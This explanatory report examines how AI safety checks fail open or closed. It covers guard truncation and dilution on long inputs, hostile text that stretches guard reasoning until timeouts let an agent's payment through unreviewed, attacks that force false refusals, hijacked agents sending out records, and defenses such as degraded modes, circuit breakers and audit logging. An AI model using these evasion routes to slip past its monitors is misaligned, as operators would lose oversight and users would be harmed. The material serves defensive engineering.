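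The hypothetical classifier that loses 2% of its verdicts lets through about 30 of 1,000 harmful requests a day if the system fails open. If the senders of 100 of the 1,000 know how to make the classifier fail, about 127 get through. The overall rate of missing verdicts rises only from 2% to 2.01%, so an operator watching that rate would not notice the change.

### Two weaknesses described in 1998

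In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) analyzed network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of network traffic for signs of attack. They called these passive monitors inherently fail-open because traffic reaches its destination whether or not the monitors are working. An attacker who crashes the monitor or exhausts its resources can attack the network as if the monitor weren't there. A firewall, by contrast, sits in the path of the traffic, and a good one leaves the network unreachable when it crashes. In this report's terms, the monitor is an asynchronous check and the firewall is a blocking one.

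A working monitor can also read a different message from the one the receiving computer reads. Computers send messages in packets, which the receiver inspects and reassembles. If the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects, an attacker can add text that only the monitor sees. If the monitor rejects a packet that the receiver accepts, it misses part of the message. Making the monitor stricter reduces the first problem but worsens the second. To avoid both, the monitor has to treat every packet exactly as the receiver does, but receivers differ. For example, when packet fragments overlapped, Windows NT kept the older data, while several other systems sometimes kept the newer data.

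Limits on memory can create the same mismatch. A monitor has to store the pieces of an incomplete message until the rest arrive, so a flood of messages that never finish can fill its memory. Discarding old pieces frees space, but a monitor that discards them sooner than the receiver does will miss messages that the receiver later completes. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found each one vulnerable to every class of attack they described.

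### An intrusion that used a fail-open default

CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access*, an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency published with the FBI in March 2022, describes attackers who disabled a login check at a nongovernmental organization. The organization used Duo, a multi-factor service that asks for a second proof of identity after a password. The attack, which began as early as May 2021, went as follows:

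1. The attackers guessed the password of an inactive account. Duo's default settings let them register their own device for it.
2. They used a flaw in Windows to gain administrator rights.
3. They changed a setting so that the login software could no longer reach Duo's server. Duo for Windows failed open by default, so active accounts no longer needed the second proof.
4. They logged in to other accounts and reached the organization's cloud storage and e-mail.

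The attackers already had administrator rights when they used the fail-open default, so it didn't give them their initial access. It did let them log in to more accounts using only stolen passwords. If the service had failed closed, the same change would have locked out the staff, who would probably have investigated. Attackers with administrator rights might still have found another way to disable the check.

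CISA notes that any multi-factor authentication product can fail open and advises organizations to review this setting before they deploy one. It also recommends software that detects unauthorized changes to system files. Similarly, an operator of an AI service could set an alarm for any change to the address the gateway uses to reach its safety check.

### Checking less than the model reads

Suppose a safety check can read at most 4,000 tokens, while the model can read 100,000. A user pastes in a 20,000-token cookbook, followed by a request for a shopping list. If the software sends the check only the first 4,000 tokens, the check correctly finds nothing wrong in that fifth of the book, but the model also reads the request, which the check never received.

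How the software handles the excess text determines whether the operator can detect the problem:

| Treatment of the long input | What the calling program receives | Does a fail-closed setting help? |
|---|---|---|
| The check rejects it | An error | Yes, because the verdict is missing |
| The software cuts it to 4,000 tokens | "Allow" | No, because a verdict has arrived |
| The software splits it into five pieces | Five verdicts | Yes, if the program requires all five |

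Truncated text is the hardest case to detect because the check returns a valid verdict for the part it processed, and nothing in the response shows that the rest was not checked.

A safety check can fail without an attacker. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a guard whose default text encoder reads only 256 tokens. In one benchmark, each input contained a passage, followed by a question and an answer for the guard to verify. The limit cut off the question and answer in more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens, and in all longer ones.

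A guard model's developer may also let the operator decide how to handle long inputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens. For longer inputs, the model relies on surrounding software, which can cut the text, send it elsewhere or check it through a moving window. Two operators using the same model could therefore have very different protection against long prompts.

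### How products handle input they can't read

Google's Model Armor can scan documents through some integrations but not others. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes a connector that scans attached documents of up to 4 MB. Google Cloud's integration of Model Armor with Gemini models can't screen prompts that contain documents, and Google tells customers to call Model Armor directly for those.

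| Service | Input that the check can't read | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | A document over 4 MB | The gateway blocks the request and gives the size limit |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | A link to a file, without its contents | The gateway blocks the request |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | An image | The image passes unscanned |
| Model Armor through Google Cloud | A document or other uploaded file | Screening isn't supported |
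| Claude Code's auto mode | A conversation too long for the classifier | The user decides, or the action doesn't run if no user is present |

LiteLLM's "fail_on_error" setting controls what happens both when Model Armor is down and when a document is too large for it to scan. An operator who turns the setting off to keep the assistant running during outages also lets documents over 4 MB through unscanned, even when Model Armor is working. Outages are occasional and hard for a user to cause, but anyone can avoid the scan by attaching a large enough file.

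LiteLLM has a separate setting, "skip_unscannable_attachments", that lets linked files through but still blocks oversized documents and requests that encounter a Model Armor error. Oversized input could have its own setting too, since operators may reasonably want to fail open during a short outage but fail closed when a document is too large.

Claude Code doesn't stop completely when its classifier can't read the whole conversation. File reads, searches and edits inside the working folder continue because, according to Anthropic, auto mode doesn't send them to the classifier.

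### Long inputs that the check can read

A safety check can accept a long input and still misjudge it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short passages already labeled harmful or harmless inside neutral Wikipedia text, creating inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and lenient settings.

On average, the share of harmful passages that the guards caught fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of harmless inputs that they correctly allowed barely changed. Results for five of the guards show how much they varied:

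| Guard model | Harmful passages caught at 256 words | Harmful passages caught at 32,768 words | Unreadable answers at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | 39.7% |

ShieldGemma classified every 32,768-word input as safe. It returned a verdict each time, so an operator who monitored only for missing verdicts would have thought the check was working.

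To test whether length alone caused the drop, Chen and colleagues also filled long inputs with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell by only 18 points, so the main cause was dilution, meaning that the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text. In six guards that they examined more closely, attention to the harmful passage (a measure of how much the model draws on it) fell to between a third and a fifth of its former level. The inputs were artificial, but detection also fell by 33 to 41 points when the surrounding text came from real conversations, program code or Chinese Wikipedia.

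Some of the failures were missing verdicts, where the outcome depends heavily on the default. Chen and colleagues also ran 320 attack prompts that contained long series of example exchanges. One guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, caught only 10.6% of them, because 88.1% of its answers were unreadable. A program that let prompts through when the guard's answer was unreadable would have stopped about 11% of these attacks, while one that blocked those prompts would have stopped about 99%.

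Long inputs can make the main model less safe too. *LongSafety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models gave safe responses less often as the context grew. GPT-4o became less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little. These are older models, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model will refuse a harmful request in a long document when the safety check misses it.

### Input that takes too long to check

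Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so anything that prolongs the reasoning delays the verdict. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested text designed to prolong it, placed in material that an AI agent would read, such as web pages. The text made the reasoning 13 to 63 times as long across eight guard models. Six earlier methods of wasting a model's computation lengthened it by no more than 20%.

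One experiment compared failing open with failing closed. An agent attempted ten shopping tasks on a test website while a guard reviewed each action. The researchers ran the tasks without hostile text, then with it, and then with a 30-second timeout that either allowed or blocked the action.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile text | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 0 |
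| Hostile text, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 5 |
| Hostile text, timeout allows the action | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 17 |
| Hostile text, timeout blocks the action | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks could easily be due to chance. The timeouts are more informative. When the system failed open, one checkout took 11 steps, 10 of which timed out, and the agent submitted a payment that the guard hadn't reviewed. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the average delay was longer than the timeout, which suggests that the timeout didn't limit the whole delay.

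Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either default. But failing closed only lets an attacker stop the shopping, which is of little use to someone who wants to steal money. Failing open also lets an attacker get a payment through without review.

A guard with a limit on how much it can write may reach that limit before giving a verdict, so the system must still either fail open or fail closed. Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable guards are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. Their evidence is mixed. In the shopping test, the delay grew 27.6-fold with GPT-4o-mini as the guard but only 6.9-fold with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

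Guards that give short answers are harder to slow down by prolonging their output. One guard in the study, fine-tuned to write a brief analysis and a verdict, normally stopped after about 170 tokens. The researchers got very long answers from it only by also forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point. A classifier that produces a single token, such as the one in *Persona Guardrail*, should be even harder to slow down this way, though a very long input could still delay it.

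### Using a fail-closed check against other people

Failing closed lets an attacker deny service to other users. Ptacek and Newsham described an early form of this problem in intrusion detection systems that could respond to an attack by cutting connections. An attacker could trick such a system into acting against legitimate users.

False alarms can block requests just as missing verdicts can. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that make a language model's safeguard reject a legitimate user's requests. The attacker either adds text to those requests or corrupts the data used to train the safeguard. A user who finds the added text in their software or its configuration files can remove it, but they first have to suspect that the refusals have an outside cause.

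A shared guard lets one person's requests delay everyone else's. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, four agents took turns using one guard. Hostile text in one agent's material occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23% less work.

An attacker can also make the check time out for other users by sending a few slow requests. Suppose the hypothetical assistant's check can examine 20 requests at once and takes 1.28 seconds for each, as in the shopping test without hostile text. It can then check about 937 requests a minute, well above the usual 694. If a slow request takes 35.28 seconds, nine of them a minute use up all the spare capacity. They make up only 1.3% of traffic, but the queue grows until ordinary requests start to time out. Users then get errors if the system fails closed, and if it fails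 open, their requests go through unchecked along with the attacker's.

Text that delays safety checks may also persist across sessions. Zhou and colleagues planted such text in a software project's introductory file, which coding agents read early in a session. They estimate that the time spent on safety checks rose from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes per task. The text would affect every later session on that project, including other programmers' sessions, until someone removed it.

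### Defenses and what they cost

The most direct defense against truncation is to apply one size limit before the check or the model reads the text. In the cookbook example, the software could refuse anything over 4,000 tokens, or cut the text for both and tell the user. The model then never sees unchecked text, but the assistant can no longer read a whole cookbook. The limit should be counted in the check's tokens, because two models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

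Software can also verify that the text checked is the same text sent to the model. The check could return a digital fingerprint of the text it received along with its verdict, and the program could compare this with the fingerprint of the text it is about to send. If they differ, the program treats the verdict as missing. This adds almost no delay, but the developer of the check has to support it.

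A probe inside the model is another way to avoid the mismatch, because it uses activations the model computed from the full text. It still needs training on long inputs, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, calls a difficult engineering challenge. The paper introduces a probe design that is more accurate on long prompts than earlier designs.

**Overlapping segments** let a check with a small limit cover a long text. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 20,000-token cookbook needs five checks if the segments don't overlap, but a harmful sentence could be split between two segments. Overlapping them by 400 tokens takes six checks, and overlapping them by half takes nine. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that the method still depends on at least one segment containing strong enough evidence of harm. Two distant passages might be harmful only in combination.

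Splitting long inputs into shorter pieces also reduces dilution. When a guard passed a whole input, Chen and colleagues split it into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on its length, and blocked the input if the guard flagged any piece. This raised six guards' average score on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms from 64.9 to 82.0 out of 100, and from 40.2 to 79.4 for the longest inputs. A second method, which adjusts the guard's attention, raised the overall score to 76.4. It adds little computation but requires access to the guard's internals.

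Splitting a long input into pieces and checking each one creates more chances for an error. An input of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of each other, it blocks 47% of harmless inputs of this length. If it instead loses 1% of verdicts, also independently, 47% of these inputs are missing at least one verdict. Splitting also lets a single message trigger 64 checks, which makes it easier to exhaust the check's capacity.

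**Quotas for each user** limit that risk if they count checking time instead of requests. Nine costly requests a minute could overload the hypothetical check, so an attacker would need only two accounts under a quota of five requests a minute. If the operator instead stopped each check after five seconds and gave each user ten seconds of checking time a minute, an attacker would need to send 63 costly requests a minute from 32 accounts. This works only if the timeout stops the check's computation, not just the program's wait for the result.

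A quota may penalize the wrong person. If the hostile text is on a web page, it uses up the checking time of innocent users whose agents read the page. Their work stops, but the quota still protects everyone else. A legitimate user with many long documents may also reach the limit.

**Isolated capacity** keeps slow checks from delaying ordinary ones. The operator could reserve 16 of the 20 places for ordinary requests and move any check that has run for three seconds to the other four. The hostile text could no longer fill all the places, but the 16 reserved places could handle only 750 ordinary requests a minute. At 694 a minute, they would be busy 93% of the time, so queues would form whenever traffic rose. The operator would probably have to buy more servers, some of which would usually be idle.

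Blocking any content that the check hasn't fully read closes the gap that truncation leaves, but it also blocks long, harmless documents. If 1% of the hypothetical assistant's requests exceed the limit, it refuses 10,000 a day. In the invoice example, a stranger could also cause a refusal by sending the user an oversized file that looks like an invoice, because the rule would then block the whole summary. The software can avoid this by leaving out that file, summarizing the rest and naming the omitted file, so that the accountant doesn't mistake a partial total for the full one.

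## What can an assistant safely do while its checks are down?

Leaving out the unreadable invoice and summarizing the rest is a small example of a degraded mode, a reduced service that the operator offers on purpose. A degraded mode also works when a check is down altogether. The earlier comparison included only answering everyone and refusing everyone. A degraded mode can be better than both, because most requests carry little risk and the dangerous ones often need a particular tool or kind of knowledge that the operator can withhold.

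### Options between full service and none

| Reduced service | When to start it | What can still go wrong | When to return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simpler local check | The main check returns no verdicts | The local check misses more harmful content | The main check judges test prompts correctly |
| A less capable model | The check for dangerous expert help is down | The weaker model makes more mistakes and may be easier to trick | That check works again |
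| Read-only tools, or none | The action check is down | The assistant can still give bad advice or read hostile text | The action check works and someone has reviewed any half-finished task |
| Restricted topics | The check for one type of harm is down | Disguised requests get past the topic filter | That check works again |
| Prewritten answers and crisis contacts | No check is working, not even a local one | The message may not fit the person's situation | At least one output check works |
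| Queued requests | The action check is down and the action can wait | The action may be out of date by the time it runs | The check works and has screened each queued request |
| Human approval | A few actions can't wait | People approve dangerous actions | The action check works again |

Some of these options depend on software that may also be unavailable. For example, a system has to identify topics to restrict them, and the failed check may have been the only component that could. A keyword list can identify topics roughly. A bank could instead limit its assistant to questions chosen from a menu, which needs no classifier.

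Using a less capable model protects against only some harms. A small model that is weak in virology can't give much help with a biological weapon, but it can write a phishing e-mail as well as a large one can.

Claude Code's auto-mode classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, if that model isn't available for a session's first auto-mode request, the session uses another model for the classifier. The choice then stays fixed, so a session that loses its classifier later gets no replacement.

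Removing tools is simpler because it needs no second model. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode lets the agent run read-only commands and actions that the user's written rules already allow, and blocks anything that would otherwise need a prompt. This mode doesn't depend on the classifier, so it should keep working when the classifier is down. But users have to select it when they start a session, so it's more useful for scheduled jobs than for someone in the middle of a task. Read-only access also has risks, because opening a web page counts as reading and the page's address can carry private data to an attacker's site.

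The fixed crisis message suggested earlier needs a helpline number. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes showing local helplines in ChatGPT through a partner called ThroughLine. An operator who plans to show such numbers during an outage should store a copy, since the lookup service may also be down.

### Treating uncertain cases as risky

ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 experience when its age-prediction system isn't confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. The under-18 experience limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and sexual or violent role play, among other content. OpenAI had announced the same default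 earlier in *Building towards age prediction*, calling it "the safer route".

This policy covers uncertain predictions. OpenAI doesn't say what ChatGPT does if the prediction service is down, but the same default would work then too, because the account stays active and users lose only part of the service.

Some adults wrongly lose full access to ChatGPT and can restore it by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that, for many, having to give more personal details is a bigger problem than the extra click. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that verification isn't available to every account, and that a temporary fault in the mobile apps shows the option to people who can't use it. When an outage causes the restriction, the operator should lift it automatically,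 because the user didn't cause it and can't end it.

### Emergency actions

The emergency actions that *AuthGuard-R* allows during a failure, mentioned earlier, are a small set that the robot's operator authorizes in advance:

- stopping motion
- releasing dangerous force
- returning to a marked safe position
- asking a person for help

The robot may take each action only in narrowly defined states. These limits matter because an attacker can fake an emergency, and *AuthGuard-R* describes an attack that uses a false warning to make a robot stop or return to base. In an early trial, the researchers forgot to require a low battery before a return to base, and the system accepted the action. After they added the condition, the system rejected the same action. They report no test of the full set of emergency actions.

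An assistant could have a similar list of actions it may take while its checks are down. Saving a draft, canceling a scheduled e-mail, showing a crisis line and alerting the operator could all be on it, because they are easy to undo or do little harm if unnecessary. Deleting a file, even to protect its contents, should not be on the list because it can be hard to undo.

### Circuit breakers

A degraded mode has to start and stop at the right times. A circuit breaker, described earlier as a way to avoid waiting for a dead check, can trigger both changes. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, describes three states:

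1. When the breaker is closed, every call goes to the remote service and the breaker counts failures.
2. When failures reach a threshold, the breaker opens. Calls now return an error at once without reaching the service.
3. After a waiting period, the breaker is half-open and lets a trial call through. A success closes it, and a failure starts the waiting period again.

The names of the breaker's states come from electrical circuits, so they can mislead here. An open breaker stops calls to the check, but the assistant may still fail closed, fail open or enter a degraded mode. Fowler notes that the program making the call still needs a plan for when the breaker is open, such as queuing a credit card authorization or displaying old data if it's good enough.

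The breaker's threshold determines which faults open it. Fowler's sample program opens the breaker after five failures in a row, and any success resets the count. It would open quickly in a complete outage. But if the hypothetical assistant lost 2% of its verdicts at random, five losses in a row would happen about once in 319 million calls, or once in 319 days. The breaker would almost never open, although the assistant would lose 20,000 verdicts a day. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a set period instead, and Fowler suggests opening at a failure rate of, say, 50%. Neither method would catch a steady 2% loss, which needs a separate alarm.

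On an assistant with few users, one person could open Fowler's sample breaker by sending five inputs that make the check time out. Everyone would then lose the main check. An operator can make this harder by requiring failures from several accounts before the breaker opens.

The circuit breaker should close only after the classifier has judged test prompts correctly, including some it should block. A quick, error-free reply to a trial call shows that the classifier is responding, but not that its judgments are correct.

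A circuit breaker won't help with every overload. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022), written by an AWS engineer, answers "maybe" and advises readers to first work out which problem they have. An open breaker does at least stop calls to an overloaded check, which gives it time to recover.

### Last-known-good configuration

During some failures, a check can keep running without a degraded mode by failing stale, which means using its last-known-good configuration, as Cloudflare's systems now do. The software tests each new file of blocked phrases, score thresholds or approved recipients before using it. If the file is damaged or too large, the check keeps the old version and raises an alarm. The check should also save the old version to disk so that it can load it after a restart.

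A configuration file can load without errors and still contain a wrong value. If scores run from 0 to 1 and someone types a threshold of 9.0 instead of 0.9, the classifier will never block anything. Running a few known harmful prompts through the new version before adopting it would reveal the mistake.

Settings also become riskier with age. A week-old list of approved recipients may include someone who has since left the company, so the operator should set an expiry time for each file. A list of blocked phrases can probably expire later than a list of permissions.

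Claude Code applies a similar distinction to some stored verdicts. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's classifier allows a network connection, that verdict is reused only until new content enters the conversation. When the classifier evaluates a connection and denies it, the denial lasts for the rest of the turn, or for the whole run if no user is present. Reusing an old "allow" is riskier than reusing an old "deny" because new content could change what the connection is for. Changing the permission rules clears every stored verdict.

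### Asking a person instead

When the automatic check on an agent's commands is down, the agent can ask the user to review them, but a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that people are a poor substitute for that check.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The reported totals imply the following overlap:

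| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers paid less attention as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic makes Claude Code and published the result in an announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behavior the study measured. An engineer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably miss subtler ones more often.

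Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but the two groups may have been doing different work. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure doesn't show how often people approve a dangerous one.

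If the study's rates held during an outage, replacing the classifier with human approval would let through 86.4% of dangerous commands instead of 11%. Failing open would let through all of them and failing closed none. Human approval would therefore protect the user only slightly better than failing open, although it looks cautious. It would also send the user every action that the classifier normally reviews, and the extra prompts would probably make the user less careful.

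*AuthGuard-R* can require more than one approval for a risky action, but each added reviewer improves detection only modestly. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%.

During an outage, an assistant may do better to ask once about a complete task, showing the recipients and the full text, than to ask about each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users read plans before answering, but it doesn't show that they would catch more harm, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

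Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with the study if the reviewer examines one important change closely and the classifier is also working.

Auto mode also turns to the user when its classifier is working but keeps blocking actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user about the action. Approving it resumes auto mode. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. If another safety check rejects the classifier's own request, the resulting block doesn't count toward either limit. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, Claude skips the action and keeps working.

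Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which the user can supply. But if all three blocks were correct, the decision passes to a user who may be much less likely than the classifier to stop the action. A prompt that follows three refusals may get more attention, though, than the study's prompts, which came without warning.

### One outage, minute by minute

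The hypothetical assistant answers questions, sends e-mail and sometimes talks to people in distress. It receives 694 requests a minute. About seven of these ask it to send an e-mail, and 0.1% of all requests are harmful. An outside service screens prompts, answers and e-mails, and catches 99% of harmful requests. The operator also runs a small classifier on its own servers that catches 80%. The breaker counts failures in ten-second periods and opens if more than half the calls in a period fail.

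At **14:00:00**, the outside service stops responding. Each request waits half a second for a verdict and then fails closed, and the user sees a message to try again.

At **14:00:10**, the breaker opens. By now about 116 requests have failed. The software sends prompts and answers to the local classifier instead and disables the e-mail tool. Users see a banner with a notice that e-mail is paused and the number of a crisis line.

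At 14:03, a user asks the assistant to e-mail an accountant a summary of the week's invoices. The assistant writes the summary, and the local classifier allows it. The software saves the e-mail as a draft and tells the user it has not gone out. If it's urgent, the user can copy the text and send it from their own e-mail program.

At 14:06, someone writes that they want to die. The local classifier recognizes this, so the software shows a message that clinicians wrote in advance, with a helpline number for the person's country. Another person mentions giving away a dog and not needing an apartment after Friday. The local classifier misses the hint, so the model answers, and only the local classifier checks its reply. The banner is meant for people whose hints the classifier misses.

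At 14:10, the local classifier flags three times as many prompts as usual, probably because someone has noticed the outage. The software suspends accounts with several flagged prompts. It also temporarily stops answering chemistry and biology questions, including students' homework questions, because a missed request in those subjects could do the most harm.

At 14:18, a trial call to the outside service returns in 40 ms, but it allows a test prompt that the service should block, so the breaker stays open.

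**14:22.** The service has judged 20 test prompts correctly in a row. The software sends it a tenth of the traffic and keeps the rest on the local classifier.

**14:25.** The service has kept up, so it takes over all new requests, and the e-mail tool and the restricted topics return.

At 14:26, about 170 e-mails are waiting. The software asks each user whether to send the draft, because some users have already sent the text themselves and one draft proposes a call at 14:15, which has already passed. It then submits the confirmed drafts to the action check at no more than 20 a minute, to avoid overloading a service that has only just recovered.

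The assistant received about 17,000 requests in those 25 minutes. Leaving out the extra attempts at 14:10, about 17 of them were harmful, and the local classifier would have missed three or four. Failing open would have let all 17 reach the model, while failing closed would have stopped them all but turned away about 17,000 harmless requests. The result depends on the assumed 80%, which an operator would have to measure.

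Once the service is stable, it can screen the stored conversations from the outage to identify accounts to suspend and people to contact. A longer outage would need stricter measures. If the service were still down at 15:00, for example, the operator might switch to prewritten answers, because attackers would have had an hour to learn what the local classifier misses.

### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

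The plan above relies on software that runs only when something else has broken. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, argues that such software is unreliable. Gabrielson defines a fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result, and says Amazon almost never uses one. His 2019 blog post of the same name traces the article to *Modes Considered Harmful*, an internal document he wrote in 2006.

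His main example is an outage at Amazon's online store in about 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds, which it looked up in a supply chain database. The database couldn't keep up, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, the whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide because they used the same database. Without the fallback to direct queries, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

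Gabrielson uses cases like this to argue against fallbacks. A fallback is hard to test because the real conditions involve many machines failing together. A mistake in it can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. The fallback can also fail, or add load when the system can least handle it. And it gives customers a worse service when they already have a problem, since the system would use it all the time if it were as good as the main method.

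The last objection is weaker for a safety check, because a smaller service during an outage is acceptable if the alternatives are no service and an unscreened one. The other objections apply strongly to the local classifier. Suppose it normally examines a 5% sample of traffic, or about 35 requests a minute. When the breaker opens, it receives 694 a minute, or 20 times as many. If its servers can't handle the load, the assistant loses its second check within seconds of losing the first, much as Amazon's database failed after its caches did.

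Degraded modes that remove a capability are less exposed to this problem. Disabling the e-mail tool takes little new code and reduces the load on other services. It can still go wrong, for instance if the software that stores drafts has been broken since an update in March.

AWS prefers to make the main system more reliable, to let the calling program handle the error, or to send data out before anyone needs it. For example, it delivers login credentials to its servers in advance. These stay valid for many hours, so an interruption in deliveries does no immediate harm. An operator can also send out settings and recipient lists in advance.

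If a system can't do without a fallback, AWS recommends running it constantly in production. A service might run both the main method and the fallback on every request and choose between their answers at random. Any fault in the fallback then shows up during normal operation. AWS calls this failover rather than fallback because both methods are in regular use.

An operator can run both the main and local classifiers on every request and block any that either one flags. Choosing one at random would be a mistake, because the local classifier is weaker. Running both also tests the local classifier at full load and shows how many prompts it normally flags, which the operator in the worked outage needed to know at 14:10. But it causes more false alarms. If the main classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and the local one 3%, the assistant could turn away up to 40,000 harmless requests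 a day instead of 10,000. Recording the local classifier's results without acting on them avoids the extra false alarms, but doesn't test whether the assistant blocks requests that the local classifier flags.

The operator can test the rest of the plan by putting 1% of sessions into the full degraded mode every day, including the banner and the saved drafts. If only the local classifier checked those sessions, about 12 harmful requests a day would get through instead of 10. The operator can prevent most of that increase by also running the main check on those sessions and blocking what the local classifier misses. A 1% trial still wouldn't reveal the kind of fault that brought down Amazon's site, which appeared only when every server switched at once, so the operator also needs to move all traffic to the degraded mode occasionally, at a quiet hour.

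## Should an AI service stop when its audit log fails?

The outage plan in the previous section relied on the operator reviewing stored conversations later to find accounts to suspend and people to contact. If the audit log had failed too, there would have been no stored conversations to review.

A failed audit log does damage later than a safety check that fails open, which can let the very next harmful request do harm. While the log is down, the checks keep working and users notice nothing, but monitoring software can no longer find suspicious patterns, such as one account trying fifty versions of the same jailbreak. Engineers who hear of a problem some other way can't reconstruct it. If the accountant in the invoice example complains that the summary contained someone's bank password, the operator can't show what the assistant sent.

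When an audit log fails, harm can go unnoticed for longer and become much larger. Suppose hostile text hijacks an agent, which then emails ten customer records an hour to a stranger. An alarm based on the log might catch this within an hour, after ten records. Without the log, the first sign might be a customer's complaint two days later, after 480 records have been sent. A log failure is worse when a check is failing open at the same time, because nobody can find out afterward what got through.

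### Logging before or after the action

With write-before-act logging, the software records that it is about to send an e-mail, waits until the entry is safely on disk, sends the e-mail and then records the result. With background logging, it sends the e-mail straight away and puts the entry in a queue in memory, which another program writes to disk every few seconds. A crash has different effects on each:

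| Moment of the crash | Write-before-act logging | Background logging |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the e-mail goes out | An entry for an e-mail that never went out | No entry and no e-mail |
| Just after the e-mail goes out | An entry without a result | An e-mail without an entry |
| After the final write to disk | A complete entry | A complete entry |

A service that handles 2,000 requests a second and writes out its queued log entries every five seconds can lose up to 10,000 entries in a crash. If a request caused the crash, its entry is probably among those lost.

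Write-before-act logging loses fewer records, but it leaves some entries with no result, so the log doesn't show whether those e-mails were sent. After a restart, the software can list these entries and look each one up in the mail server's records, provided every e-mail carries a number that also appears in the log. It shouldn't resend them all, since some have already gone out.

Write-before-act logging makes each action wait for the log. Writing to a local disk usually takes a few milliseconds, but a remote log takes longer and may stop responding. An operator could use write-before-act logging for tool calls and log ordinary conversation in the background.

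Software that writes each log entry before acting can cancel an action it can't record. With background logging, the software has already acted by the time the write fails, so a halt stops only later actions.

### What NIST asks for

US government security rules don't require every system to stop when its log fails. NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020) is a catalog of security controls that organizations outside government can adopt voluntarily. Its control AU-5 covers logging failures. According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, which reproduces the control, an organization alerts the people responsible and may decide to do nothing more. It can also define further responses, which may depend on the type, location and severity of the failure.

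NIST adds optional or stricter requirements as numbered enhancements. AU-5(1), part of the baseline for high-impact systems, requires a warning about storage capacity. AU-5(4) requires a shutdown, but the organization can choose a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode, and decides which failures trigger it, according to myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*. The requirement doesn't apply if another log can take over. NIST also accepts that a failure may not be severe enough to justify completely stopping a system that supports an organization's core work.

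An AI operator could therefore meet AU-5(4) by keeping a second log, or by turning off an agent's tools while still letting it answer questions.

### Linux and Windows

Linux's audit service records events such as the requests that programs make to the operating system. In the older configuration covered by *V-38468*, from the cloud software project OpenStack, the service suspends its log when the disk is full, while the machine keeps running. OpenStack changes the setting so that the service sends a warning to the general system log. If that log goes to a remote server, an administrator should see the warning.

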